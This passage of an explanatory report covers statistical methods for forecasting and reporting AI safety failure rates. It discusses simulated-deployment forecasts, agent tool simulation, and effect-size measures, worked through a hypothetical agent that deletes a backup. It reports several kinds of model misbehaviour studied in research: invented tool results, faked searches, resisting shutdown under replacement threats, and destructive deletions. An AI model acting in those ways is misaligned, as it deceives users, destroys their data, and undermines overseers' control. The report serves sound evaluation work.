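OpenAI takes a different approach, which needs no assumption about the tail. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how it tests a new model on conversations that people had with the previous one:

1. Sample recent conversations, remove identifying information and cut each one off after a message from the user.
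2. Have the new model write the next response.
3. Search the responses for new kinds of misbehavior.
4. Have a grader model count the known kinds, and use their rates as the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same graders to real responses and compare.

The researchers studied four releases, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, using about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They tracked 20 categories of misbehavior, including hateful content, invented facts and false claims about using tools. The forecasts for the earlier releases were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, they registered forecasts before release. They revised these afterwards, when they improved the simulation, but fixed the revised forecasts before looking at the outcomes. After seeing the outcomes, they corrected two errors in the baselines.

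OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) measures error by dividing the larger of the forecast and true rates by the smaller. If the true rate is 20 in 100,000, forecasts of 10 and 40 in 100,000 both have an error of 2. The paper adds half a case to every count to avoid dividing by zero. It reports a median error of 1.5.

Across 60 pairs of category and release, the forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. A forecast of no change would probably correlate strongly too, because some categories are hundreds of times more common than others. Predicting the direction of change is a harder test. Among disallowed-content categories whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation got the direction right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for OpenAI's usual test, which uses prompts that had caused trouble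 before.

Those percentages come from only 13 cases, of which the forecasts from ordinary traffic got 12 right and the usual test got 7. Three of the usual test's six misses were in the extremism category, where it found no failures for any model and so predicted no change. When smaller changes are included, the forecasts from ordinary traffic were right in 20 of 27 cases and the usual test in 16. Still, the result supports using ordinary traffic to estimate ordinary rates. In its report on GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI warns that error rates on difficult prompts like those in the usual test don't represent average traffic.

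### Why the simulation didn't beat a forecast of no change

For GPT-5.4, the simulation did slightly worse on average than assuming that every rate would stay at its GPT-5.2 level, though it did better in 11 of the 20 categories. Five categories, with rates per 100,000 responses, show how uneven the results were.

| Behavior | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual | Error of the forecast | Error of assuming no change |
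|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65 | 198 | 207 | 1.04 | 3.2 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45 | 23 | 18 | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| Hateful content | 18 | 25 | 39 | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| Presenting invented facts as true | 268 | 127 | 322 | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| Calculator hacking | 11 | 1.7 | 35 | 21 | 3.2 |

Calculator hacking means using the web browser tool as a calculator while pretending to have run a search. Over a million responses, the simulation would have forecast 17 cases instead of 352. This category accounts for almost 90% of the simulation's overall shortfall against the no-change forecast.

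The simulation did better where rates changed a lot. It was more accurate than the forecast of no change in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. This is of limited help to a developer, because nobody knows before release which categories will change that much.

To find the source of the errors, Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations after release. Any difference between those simulated rates and the real ones must come from the simulated environment, because the model and the traffic are the same. Any difference between GPT-5.4's simulated rates on these conversations and on GPT-5.2's must come from changed traffic. The two errors multiply and can partly cancel. If the environment halves a behavior's rate and the older traffic raises it by half, the forecast is only 25% too low.

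The environment caused most of the largest errors, including much of the calculator-hacking error. With a perfect environment, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5. Williams and colleagues suspect the main problem was that they generated the simulated responses with different software from the live product. They say they have since fixed this. If they are right, later forecasts should be much better, but confirming that will require another release.

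Changes in traffic also affect failure rates. For a typical category, the rate varied more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next. Some of this variation may come from system prompt updates, but it still suggests developers should replay their most recent conversations.

### Agents with tools

Replaying an agent's work is harder, because the agent's next step depends on files, servers and websites that have changed since the original run. Letting an unreleased model act on the real ones could cause the damage the developer wants to forecast. OpenAI therefore had a second language model simulate the tools, and tested this on about 120,000 coding-agent runs by its own employees.

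The researchers gave this stand-in the record of the original run, a copy of the code as it was at the time, a database of past tool calls with their results, and read-only access to network services. Another model then saw a real continuation and a simulated one, and had to pick the real one. It picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the stand-in lacked the extra information and 49.5% of the time when the stand-in had all of it, which is about the rate expected from guessing.

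When GPT-5.4 replayed its own runs this way, it misbehaved at close to the real rates. That is encouraging, but it tests only the environment. The paper also gives forecasts for the next model, GPT-5.5, but doesn't compare them with its later behavior.

Such a simulation would be useful for the backup agent because deleting a simulated backup does no harm. If each of 120,000 runs includes one relevant decision, the developer should expect about 12 deletions before the fine-tune and 24 after it. Those counts are enough for the developer to notice a problem, but not quite enough to establish that the rate has doubled.

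### Reaching past the sample or measuring real traffic

Jones and colleagues' method can forecast failures rarer than any in the test set, but only if the linear trend it extrapolates continues beyond the test data. Simulation doesn't require that assumption, but it can measure only failures that appear in the sample. Simulated prompts are realistic enough that models rarely classify them as tests. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of simulated conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real ones and nearly all examples from conventional test sets.

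The method can detect rarer failures when someone is looking for them. OpenAI says that it can't measure known behaviors that occur in fewer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. Williams and colleagues assumed that their audit would notice any new behavior that appeared at least ten times. After release, they audited about 700,000 GPT-5.4 conversations, enough to rule out new behaviors more common than about 1 in 35,000. By the same rule, their roughly 200,000 GPT-5.2 conversations would rule out only new behaviors more common than 1 in 10,000, the backup agent's original failure rate.

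A developer could combine the two methods by measuring failure rates on the openings of real conversations and extrapolating from the riskiest ones. Schwarzer and Niekum's results on WildChat are a reason for caution, because the extrapolated forecasts were too low on real prompts. For a severe failure, the developer should also search deliberately for dangerous situations, because neither method will reliably reveal a rare kind of prompt that nobody has sampled.

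Outside evaluators usually have no access to private conversations, but they can run a weaker version of the simulation. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024. The average error was 2.4, compared with 1.75 for recent OpenAI traffic, and 64% of the time the forecasts correctly identified which of two models would do better. That is accurate enough for a rough comparison of common problems in chatbots, but it provides little evidence about agents.

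### Users who adapt and uses that change

Both methods assume that future prompts will resemble past ones. Jones and colleagues drew their test and deployment queries from the same source and didn't study attackers who change their approach after a refusal. OpenAI's simulation replays attacks that people tried on the previous model and stops after one response, so it can't show how a user would exploit what the new model says. In early experiments, though, Williams and colleagues found no clear benefit from simulating more turns. If attackers adapt by concentrating on the riskiest prompts, the average failure rate over past traffic is a poor guide to the number of failures.

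Ordinary users also change their habits, especially when a model becomes capable of new tasks. For example, one version of the backup agent deletes the backup only when there are no old logs, which is the case in 1% of situations. If people start running the agent every hour instead of every week, there will more often be no old logs left to delete. If the share of such situations rises to 3%, the agent will delete 300 backups per million decisions instead of 100, which is a larger increase than the fine-tune caused, without any change to its weights.

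No test before release could have measured that change, but monitoring can catch it early. Jones and colleagues suggest tracking the highest failure rates during deployment and updating the forecast as new prompts arrive. Even a simple count of the backup agent's deletions would help. The developer expects about 10 in the first 100,000 decisions, so 30 would be a clear sign that the forecast no longer holds.

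## Reporting effect sizes

Once a developer has measured or forecast failure rates for both versions of the agent, the person deciding whether to release the new one may see only one or two numbers. The same pair of rates can look alarming or negligible depending on how the developer compares them.

### Four comparisons of the same two rates

Let p₀ be the failure rate before a change and p₁ the rate after it.

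- The risk difference is p₁ − p₀, usually given in percentage points.
- The risk ratio is p₁/p₀.
- The odds ratio is [p₁/(1−p₁)] / [p₀/(1−p₀)]. Its natural logarithm is the shift in log-odds, so a shift of 0.69 is an odds ratio of 2.
- The number needed to harm is 1/(p₁ − p₀), the average number of decisions it takes for the change to cause one extra failure.

The table compares the backup agent with an agent that had a 50% chance of some failure before fine-tuning raised the log-odds of that failure by the same amount.

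| | Backup deletion | Failure starting at an even split |
|---|---|---|
| Rates | 0.01% → 0.02% | 50% → 67% |
| Risk difference | 0.01 points | 16.7 points |
| Risk ratio | 2 | 1.33 |
| Odds ratio | 2.0002 | 2 |
| Number needed to harm | 10,000 | 6 |

Any of these numbers can mislead when reported alone. Rounded to one decimal place, the backup agent's risk difference would appear as 0.0, suggesting no change, although the fine-tune causes the loss of 100 more backups per million decisions. The risk ratio makes the backup agent look like the worse case, although the other fine-tune adds over 1,600 times as many failures per decision. The odds ratios make the two cases look identical, and a reader who took an odds ratio of 2 to mean "twice as likely" would think that 50% had become 100%. A number needed to harm of 10,000 sounds reassuring, but customers make 10,000 such decisions a day, so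 it means about one extra failure every day. It also leaves out the starting rate, since a rise from 30% to 30.01% gives the same number.

### When an odds ratio can be read as a risk ratio

The odds ratio equals the risk ratio multiplied by (1 − p₀)/(1 − p₁). When failures become more common, this factor is above 1, so the odds ratio always exaggerates the increase. If both rates are below 10%, it does so by at most 11%, and statisticians often use 10% as the cutoff, according to Tsubota and Beppu (2025), in *Improved Risk Ratio Approximation by Complementary Log-Log Models*. Above the cutoff the gap widens quickly. A rise from 30% to 60% doubles the rate, but the odds ratio is 3.5. A reader who knows the starting rate can convert one into the other:

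risk ratio = odds ratio / (1 − p₀ + p₀ × odds ratio)

A failure that is rare per decision can be common over many decisions. Over 10,000 independent decisions, the chance that the agent deletes the backup at least once rises from 63% to 86%. The risk ratio is then 1.37 and the odds ratio 3.7, although the same fine-tune doubled the rate per decision. Tsubota and Beppu recommend the complementary log ratio, ln(1−p₁)/ln(1−p₀), and prove that it is always closer to the risk ratio than the odds ratio is. It also stays the same over repeated attempts, because the chance of no failure in n attempts is (1−p)ⁿ and n cancels out of the ratio. Here it is 2 for both one decision and 10,000. Two evaluators who made different numbers of attempts per prompt could compare their results this way, as long as the attempts were independent and every prompt had the same failure rate.

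The 10% rule can also fail when the average rate is tiny. Suppose the agent deletes the backup half the time in 2 of 10,000 situations and never in the rest, so its average failure rate is 1 in 10,000. If the fine-tune raises the log-odds by 0.69 in the risky situations, it doubles the odds there. The failure rate in those situations rises from 50% to 67%, and the average rises to 1.33 in 10,000. A reader who treated the within-situation odds ratio of 2 as a risk ratio would expect 2 in 10,000. Before reading an odds ratio that way, the evaluator has to know that failures are rare in each situation, not just on average.

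### The argument for odds ratios

Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue for odds ratios in *Propensity Inference* (2026). They studied what makes models do things that people wouldn't approve of, such as suppressing a message that recommends shutting the AI down. They built 11 simulated work settings and varied 12 features independently and at random. Six features, such as a threat to replace the AI, were strategic, meaning that they should matter to an AI pursuing its own ends. The other six, such as the date or the amount of irrelevant material, were not strategic. The researchers collected 628,653 samples from 23 models, and a language model classified 21% of the samples as misbehavior.

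They then fitted a logistic regression, which treats the log-odds of misbehavior as a sum. Each model has a starting level in each setting, and each feature adds a fixed positive or negative amount. Raising e to that amount gives the feature's odds ratio.

The researchers mainly argue that a rise from 1% to 5% is a much bigger change in the model than a rise from 50% to 54%, though both are four percentage points. The odds ratios are 5.2 and 1.2, respectively. On the log-odds scale, going from 1% to 2%, from 5% to 10%, from 33% to 50% and from 96% to 98% are all about the same change. This suits their purpose, because in percentage points the same shift in log-odds would look much larger near 50% than where misbehavior was rare.

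The researchers also prefer to study changes instead of absolute rates. A model that resists shutdown in a test may have a general tendency to preserve itself, or it may do almost anything that a contrived enough scenario suggests. Removing the threat of shutdown and measuring how much the resistance falls helps separate these explanations in a way that a single rate doesn't. The absolute rates also mean little outside the experiment, because the first versions of the settings typically produced no misbehavior and the researchers rewrote them until some appeared.

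Rewriting a scenario until the model misbehaves creates a problem that Järviniemi and colleagues call circular analysis. Suppose researchers adjust a scenario containing a threat until the model misbehaves, then remove the threat and see less misbehavior. They would expect some decline even if the threat had no effect, because they kept the version with the threat for its high rate of misbehavior. To limit this problem, Järviniemi and colleagues tested each rewrite on random combinations of features and on randomly chosen models.

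Strategic and non-strategic features explained about equal amounts of the misbehavior. The largest effects came from giving the AI a goal, a conflict between its goal and people's, instructions not to do anything people would disapprove of, and instructions about acting independently. Whether the misbehavior could succeed made little difference. More capable models were not clearly more or less strategic, though they tended to respond more strongly to goal conflicts.

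Very large odds ratios can be misleading. The effect of goal conflict on the Claude 4.5 models was too large to fit on the graph, mostly because of one setting in which they almost never misbehaved without the conflict. The misbehavior in that setting was failing to send an email the user had requested, and the models had often just asked for clarification first.

### The argument for absolute rates

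Someone deciding whether to release a model needs to know how many failures to expect and how much harm they will do. The extra harm is the risk difference times the number of decisions times the harm per failure. A rise in the failure rate from 33% to 50% adds 17 times as many failures as a rise from 1% to 2%, so treating the two as equal makes no sense if every failure does the same harm.

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) reports both kinds of measure. Gringras tested whether a model's safety scores change when developers wrap it in a scaffold, the software that turns a model into an agent. Six models were run on four benchmarks, which covered social bias, truthfulness, sycophancy and refusing harmful requests without refusing harmless ones. Each model answered directly and through three scaffolds. In ReAct, the model reasons and uses simple tools in a loop. In the multi-agent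 scaffold, a second copy of the model criticizes the answer. In map-reduce, the model splits the question into parts, answers them separately and combines the results. Gringras registered the hypotheses in advance and analyzed 60,112 responses.

| Scaffold | Safe responses | Risk difference, in points (95% interval) | Odds ratio for a safe response | Number needed to harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.9% | | | |
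| ReAct | 75.1% | −0.8 (−1.2 to −0.2) | 0.96 | 133 |
| Multi-agent | 75.0% | −0.8 (−1.5 to −0.2) | 0.95 | 119 |
| Map-reduce | 68.6% | −7.3 (−8.1 to −6.4) | 0.64 | 14 |

The last row shows why readers need the rates as well. An odds ratio of 0.64 means the odds of a safe response fell by 36%, but the number of safe responses fell by only about 10%, and the number of unsafe ones rose by 30%. The two rates in that row give an odds ratio of 0.69 instead of 0.64 because Gringras calculated the ratio within each model and benchmark, and averaging over groups with different starting rates pulls an odds ratio toward 1.

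A number needed to harm depends on the mix of prompts. For map-reduce, it was 5 on the truthfulness benchmark and 12 on the bias benchmark, while scores on the refusal benchmark improved. The number is also less certain than it looks when the risk difference is small. For ReAct, the interval for the risk difference corresponds to a number needed to harm from about 80 to 500.

Part of map-reduce's effect may come from a change in question format rather than a change in safety, because the scaffold usually dropped the answer options when it split up a multiple-choice question. In a separate experiment, Gringras found that switching the same questions from multiple-choice to open-ended form was enough to move safety scores by 5 to 20 points, partly because the two forms need different scoring methods.

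The disagreement is mostly about what each measure is for, and a developer can use both in sequence. *Reporting of cluster randomised crossover trials*, a guideline for medical research, notes that relative effects are generally more stable when the baseline risk changes, but can make an effect seem larger than it is when the outcome is rare. It recommends reporting both relative and absolute effects. For the backup agent, the developer could measure an odds ratio in a test designed to provoke deletions, apply it to the deletion rate in ordinary use, and multiply the resulting rate by the number of decisions to estimate how many deletions to expect. This works only if the fine-tune shifts the log-odds by the same amount in the test and in ordinary use.

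Few medical researchers follow the advice to report both an absolute and a relative effect with intervals. *Current practice in analysing and reporting binary outcome data*, a review of published trials, found that only 8% did. The review suggests reporting the rate in each group and one measure of effect, a simpler rule that would suit AI evaluations well.

### Intervals for small counts

Comparing two rates requires an interval for their difference. Suppose the developer runs each version of the backup agent on 235,000 decisions and counts 24 deletions before the fine-tune and 47 after it. The 95% intervals for the two rates overlap slightly, at 0.65 to 1.52 per 10,000 before and 1.47 to 2.66 per 10,000 after. The risk difference is 0.98 per 10,000, with a 95% interval of 0.28 to 1.68, which excludes zero. The separate intervals can overlap even when the interval for the difference excludes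 zero, because it is unlikely that one estimate is far too low while the other is far too high.

The usual method calculates the risk ratio's confidence interval from its logarithm, which has a standard error of about √(1/24 + 1/47), or 0.25. The ratio is 1.96, with a 95% interval of 1.2 to 3.2. The data are good evidence that deletions became more common, but they fit a 20% increase almost as well as a tripling.

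If the failure counts were 0 and 5, the risk ratio would be infinite. A common fix is to add half a failure to each count, which gives a ratio of 11. Adding a tenth of a failure gives 51, so the result depends almost entirely on the amount added. An exact calculation shows only that the ratio is probably above 0.92, which doesn't quite rule out equal rates. The developer should report the raw counts and this lower limit. If both counts are zero, the data contain no information about the ratio, and the developer should instead report an upper bound on each version's failure rate.

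Järviniemi and colleagues saw no misbehavior in 74 of their 253 combinations of model and setting. They used a Bayesian model, which starts from a prior (an assumption about which effects are plausible) and updates it with the data. Their prior put most odds ratios between about 1/7 and 7, so a combination with no observed misbehavior gets a finite estimate near 1 with a wide interval. This is a reasonable way to handle zeros, but a reader could mistake the estimate for a finding of no effect. The researchers left six models out of one comparison because their results mostly reflected the prior.

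### Shared prompts and long lists of behaviors

Evaluators usually give both versions of a model the same prompts. This makes the comparison more precise, because a difficult prompt tends to raise both failure rates and much of its effect cancels in the difference. Gringras accounted for this with a cluster bootstrap, which draws prompts at random from the original set, with repeats allowed, and keeps all the responses to each one. Repeating this 2,000 times shows how much the difference depends on the choice of prompts. For ReAct, the bootstrap interval was −1.2 to −0.2 points, which excludes zero, while a formula that treated the responses as independent gave −1.7 to 0.2, which includes it.

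A result can also be less certain than it seems when a few of the shared prompts produce many of the failures. In *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, 81.7% of prompt-model combinations produced no failures in three samples. If 20 of the backup agent's 47 deletions came from repeated samples of one situation, the apparent doubling might reflect a change in that situation alone. A cluster bootstrap would reveal this, because about 37% of the redrawn sets would leave that situation out. The developer should therefore report how many different prompts produced failures.

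Testing more behaviors makes false alarms more likely. If a fine-tune changes nothing and the developer tests 20 independent behaviors at the 5% level, there is a 64% chance that at least one will seem to have changed. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if nothing had changed. Holm's correction, which Gringras used, multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on. The p-value for the backup deletion counts of 24 and 47 is about 0.006. If backup deletion was one of 20 behaviors tested and had the smallest p-value, the correction would raise it to 0.13, and the doubling would no longer be significant.

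I think a developer should be reluctant to dismiss a possible rise in a severe failure as a chance result of testing many behaviors, since missing a real rise may do far more harm than a false alarm. A better plan is to name the most important behaviors before testing, list everything tested, and retest any suspicious behavior with fresh samples. The fresh samples also give a fairer estimate, because the largest increase in a long list is probably an overestimate.

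### No significant change or shown to be small

A result that isn't statistically significant can still be compatible with a large change. *PresenceBench* (Arroyo Gallego, Ruiz Moreno and colleagues, 2026) studied whether models give better answers when software gives them information about the user's state, such as how focused the user is. With one way of providing this information, 6 of 72 cases included a safety failure, compared with 1 of 72 in the comparison group. The difference of 6.9 percentage points was not significant (p = 0.116), but its interval runs from −0.6 to 15.7 points, so the true effect could be close to zero or more than twice the estimate. The researchers flagged the result for follow-up. Reporting only "no significant effect on safety" would have been correct, but it would have left out the possible large increase in failures.

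To show that a change is small, an evaluator first chooses a margin, the largest change that wouldn't matter. Two one-sided tests then check whether the data rule out a larger change in either direction. In practice, the evaluator checks whether the whole 90% confidence interval lies between minus and plus the margin. Gringras chose a margin of 2 points in either direction as the smallest difference likely to affect a deployment decision. For ReAct, the interval was −1.19 to −0.30, which excludes zero and lies within the margin, so the effect was statistically significant and shown to be small.

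That margin would be useless for the backup agent, which could pass even if its failure rate rose from 0.01% to 2%, a 200-fold increase. Gringras notes that 2 points mean something different at a baseline of 98% than at 70%. For rare failures, the developer should base the margin on how much harm it would accept, or set it as a ratio to the baseline rate. Suppose the developer can tolerate a relative increase of up to 50%. If both versions actually delete the backup once in 10,000 decisions on average, the developer would need about 750,000 rollouts per version to have an 80% chance of showing that the increase is below this limit. Few developers will run that many, and those who run fewer should report how large an increase they couldn't rule out.

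A small average change can hide large effects on individual benchmarks or models. ReAct passed the equivalence test on all the benchmarks combined, but scores on the refusal benchmark fell by 5.2 points. Only 4 of the 12 combinations of scaffold and benchmark passed when tested separately. On the sycophancy benchmark, map-reduce changed the average score by 0.4 points, because Claude Opus 4.6 lost 16.8 points while Llama 4 gained 18.8. A company that plans to deploy one of these models needs the result for that model.

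### Log-probability and KL divergence as warning signs

The same change in average log-probability, or the same KL divergence between two versions of a model, can accompany a rise, a fall, or no change in the failure rate, so neither measure is an effect size for behavior.

The size of a KL divergence can depend heavily on its direction. Suppose training leaves the agent as it was in 99% of runs and makes it do something new in the other 1%. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) proves that the divergence averaged over the old model's samples then can't exceed −ln(0.99), about 0.01 nats. This bound holds for any new behavior, from adding a joke to a comment to deleting every file the agent finds. Averaged over the new model's samples, the divergence depends on how unlikely the behavior used to be. If its old probability was one in a billion, the divergence is at least 0.15 nats. A developer who wants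 early warning of new behavior should therefore sample from the new model, although a large value doesn't show whether the behavior is harmful.

For models that reason before answering, the divergence can be large because the reasoning text has changed, even if the final answers would be nearly the same given the same reasoning (*Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, 2026). Low divergence doesn't prove safety either. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) compares a base model with a version trained on a safer model's reasoning, and reports that unsafe responses had a lower average divergence than safe ones. The paper attributes the unsafe responses to habits that the base model already had.

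*NeuronGuard* (2026) applies Pinsker's inequality to safety training. According to the inequality, the probability of any event changes by at most √(KL/2). For this bound to guarantee that the deletion rate rose by at most 0.01 percentage points, the KL divergence would have to be no more than 0.00000002 nats. Rounding alone can cause a much larger divergence.

These measures are still worth reporting when a test is too small to show any failures. If the developer runs each version 1,000 times and sees no deletions, the counts provide almost no evidence about whether the deletion rate doubled. The developer can write a few dozen commands that would delete the backup and compute their log-probabilities under both versions. If most of them rise by about 0.7 nats, a larger test is worth the money. KL divergence on harmful requests can serve as a similar signal. In *DataShield* (2026), this divergence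 stayed very small after fine-tuning on harmless examples chosen for their low risk of weakening safety training. The developer should label these results as probability shifts and report them alongside the upper bounds on the failure rates.

### Weighing failures by severity

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, propose 12 measures of reliability in four groups. Consistency covers whether an agent behaves the same way when it repeats a task. Robustness covers whether it copes with changed conditions, and predictability covers whether its confidence matches its results. Safety covers how often it breaks rules and how bad the consequences are. Their overall score is the average of the first three groups. It excludes safety because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm in the other 1% would still score well on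 average. They treat safety separately, as a hard constraint that any decline violates.

Gringras gives a statistical reason to distrust combined scores. A measure of how consistently an average of the four benchmarks would distinguish the models was 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, with an interval from 0 to 0.88. That interval is too wide to show whether the average is nearly worthless or quite good. *When Do Language Models Cross the Line?* (2026) avoids combining scales. It reports rate differences for each model and scenario, and compares different kinds of risk only by whether the rate rose or fell and whether the direction was the same in three repetitions. This is cautious, but matching directions are weak evidence by themselves, because three differences due to chance would all have the same sign a quarter of the time.

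Within safety, Rabanser and colleagues do combine frequency and severity:

safety score = 1 − (probability of a violation × average severity of a violation)

A low-severity violation counts as 0.25, a medium one as 0.5 and a high one as 1. If a task includes several violations, only the worst counts. Multiplying probability by severity is a standard way to calculate risk, but the result depends heavily on these weights.

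Suppose the backup agent also saves files in the wrong folder in 1% of decisions, a low-severity violation. The fine-tune halves this rate but doubles the rate of deletions. The safety score improves from 0.9974 to 0.9986. But if a misplaced file costs $50 and a lost backup costs $5 million, the expected loss per decision rises from about $500 to about $1,000. Under the weights of 0.25 and 1, a lost backup counts four times as much as a misplaced file, but it costs 100,000 times as much.

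Weights based on actual harm would solve this when that harm can be estimated. Reporting a separate rate for each level of severity is safer. Rabanser and colleagues note that aviation regulators do this for the worst outcomes, with a target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours.

### A report for the backup agent

There is little official guidance on reporting such results. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a best-practice guide by the government AI institutes in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, excludes how to interpret results and how to test how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards agency NIST, warns that common ways of reporting benchmark results may rely on unstated assumptions or fail to quantify uncertainty accurately.

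*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) usefully repeats its forecast of failures in deployment with a strict, a medium and a broad definition of failure. The strict definition counts only harmful answers, the medium one also counts other answers that aren't refusals, and the broad one also counts gibberish.

A developer who counted 24 and 47 deletions by the backup agent could summarize the result like this: "The fine-tune raised the rate of backup deletions from about 1.0 to 2.0 per 10,000 decisions. At a million decisions a year, we expect about 100 more lost backups, and the data are compatible with anything from 28 to 168." The full report could look like this, with 95% intervals in parentheses.

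| Result | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Deletions in 235,000 decisions | 24 | 47 |
| Rate per 10,000 decisions | 1.0 (0.7 to 1.5) | 2.0 (1.5 to 2.7) |
| At least one deletion in 100 repeated attempts | 1.0% (0.7% to 1.5%) | 2.0% (1.5% to 2.6%) |
| At least one deletion in a run with 200 decisions | 2.0% (1.3% to 3.0%) | 3.9% (2.9% to 5.2%) |
| Expected deletions in a million decisions | 102 (65 to 152) | 200 (147 to 266) |

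| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Behavior | Any command that would delete the shared backup; the test had no file-system protection, so every such command counts as a lost backup |
| Judge | A program flags commands that touch the backup's location, and a person reads every flag; the program caught all 50 deletions planted as a check, so it probably misses fewer than 6% |
| Settings | Temperature 1.0, no truncation, reasoning on, same serving software and hardware for both versions |
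| Prompts | 235,000 different situations drawn from recent customer use, one sample per version in each; the 71 deletions came from 71 different situations |
| Risk difference | 1.0 per 10,000 decisions (0.3 to 1.7) |
| Risk ratio | 2.0 (1.2 to 3.2); the odds ratio is the same to two decimal places |
| Number needed to harm | About 10,200 decisions (5,900 to 36,000) |
| Severity | High; at $5 million per lost backup, the expected loss rises by $490 per decision ($140 to $840) |
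| Other behaviors tested | 19, each reported separately with its counts; the developer named backup deletion as the main one before the test |
| Probability shift | The median log-probability of 40 written-out deletion commands rose by 0.7 nats |
| Assumptions | Customers' future situations resemble the sampled ones; repeated attempts are independent and have the average failure rate; the hazard stays constant during a run; nobody is trying to provoke a deletion, except in the row on repeated attempts |
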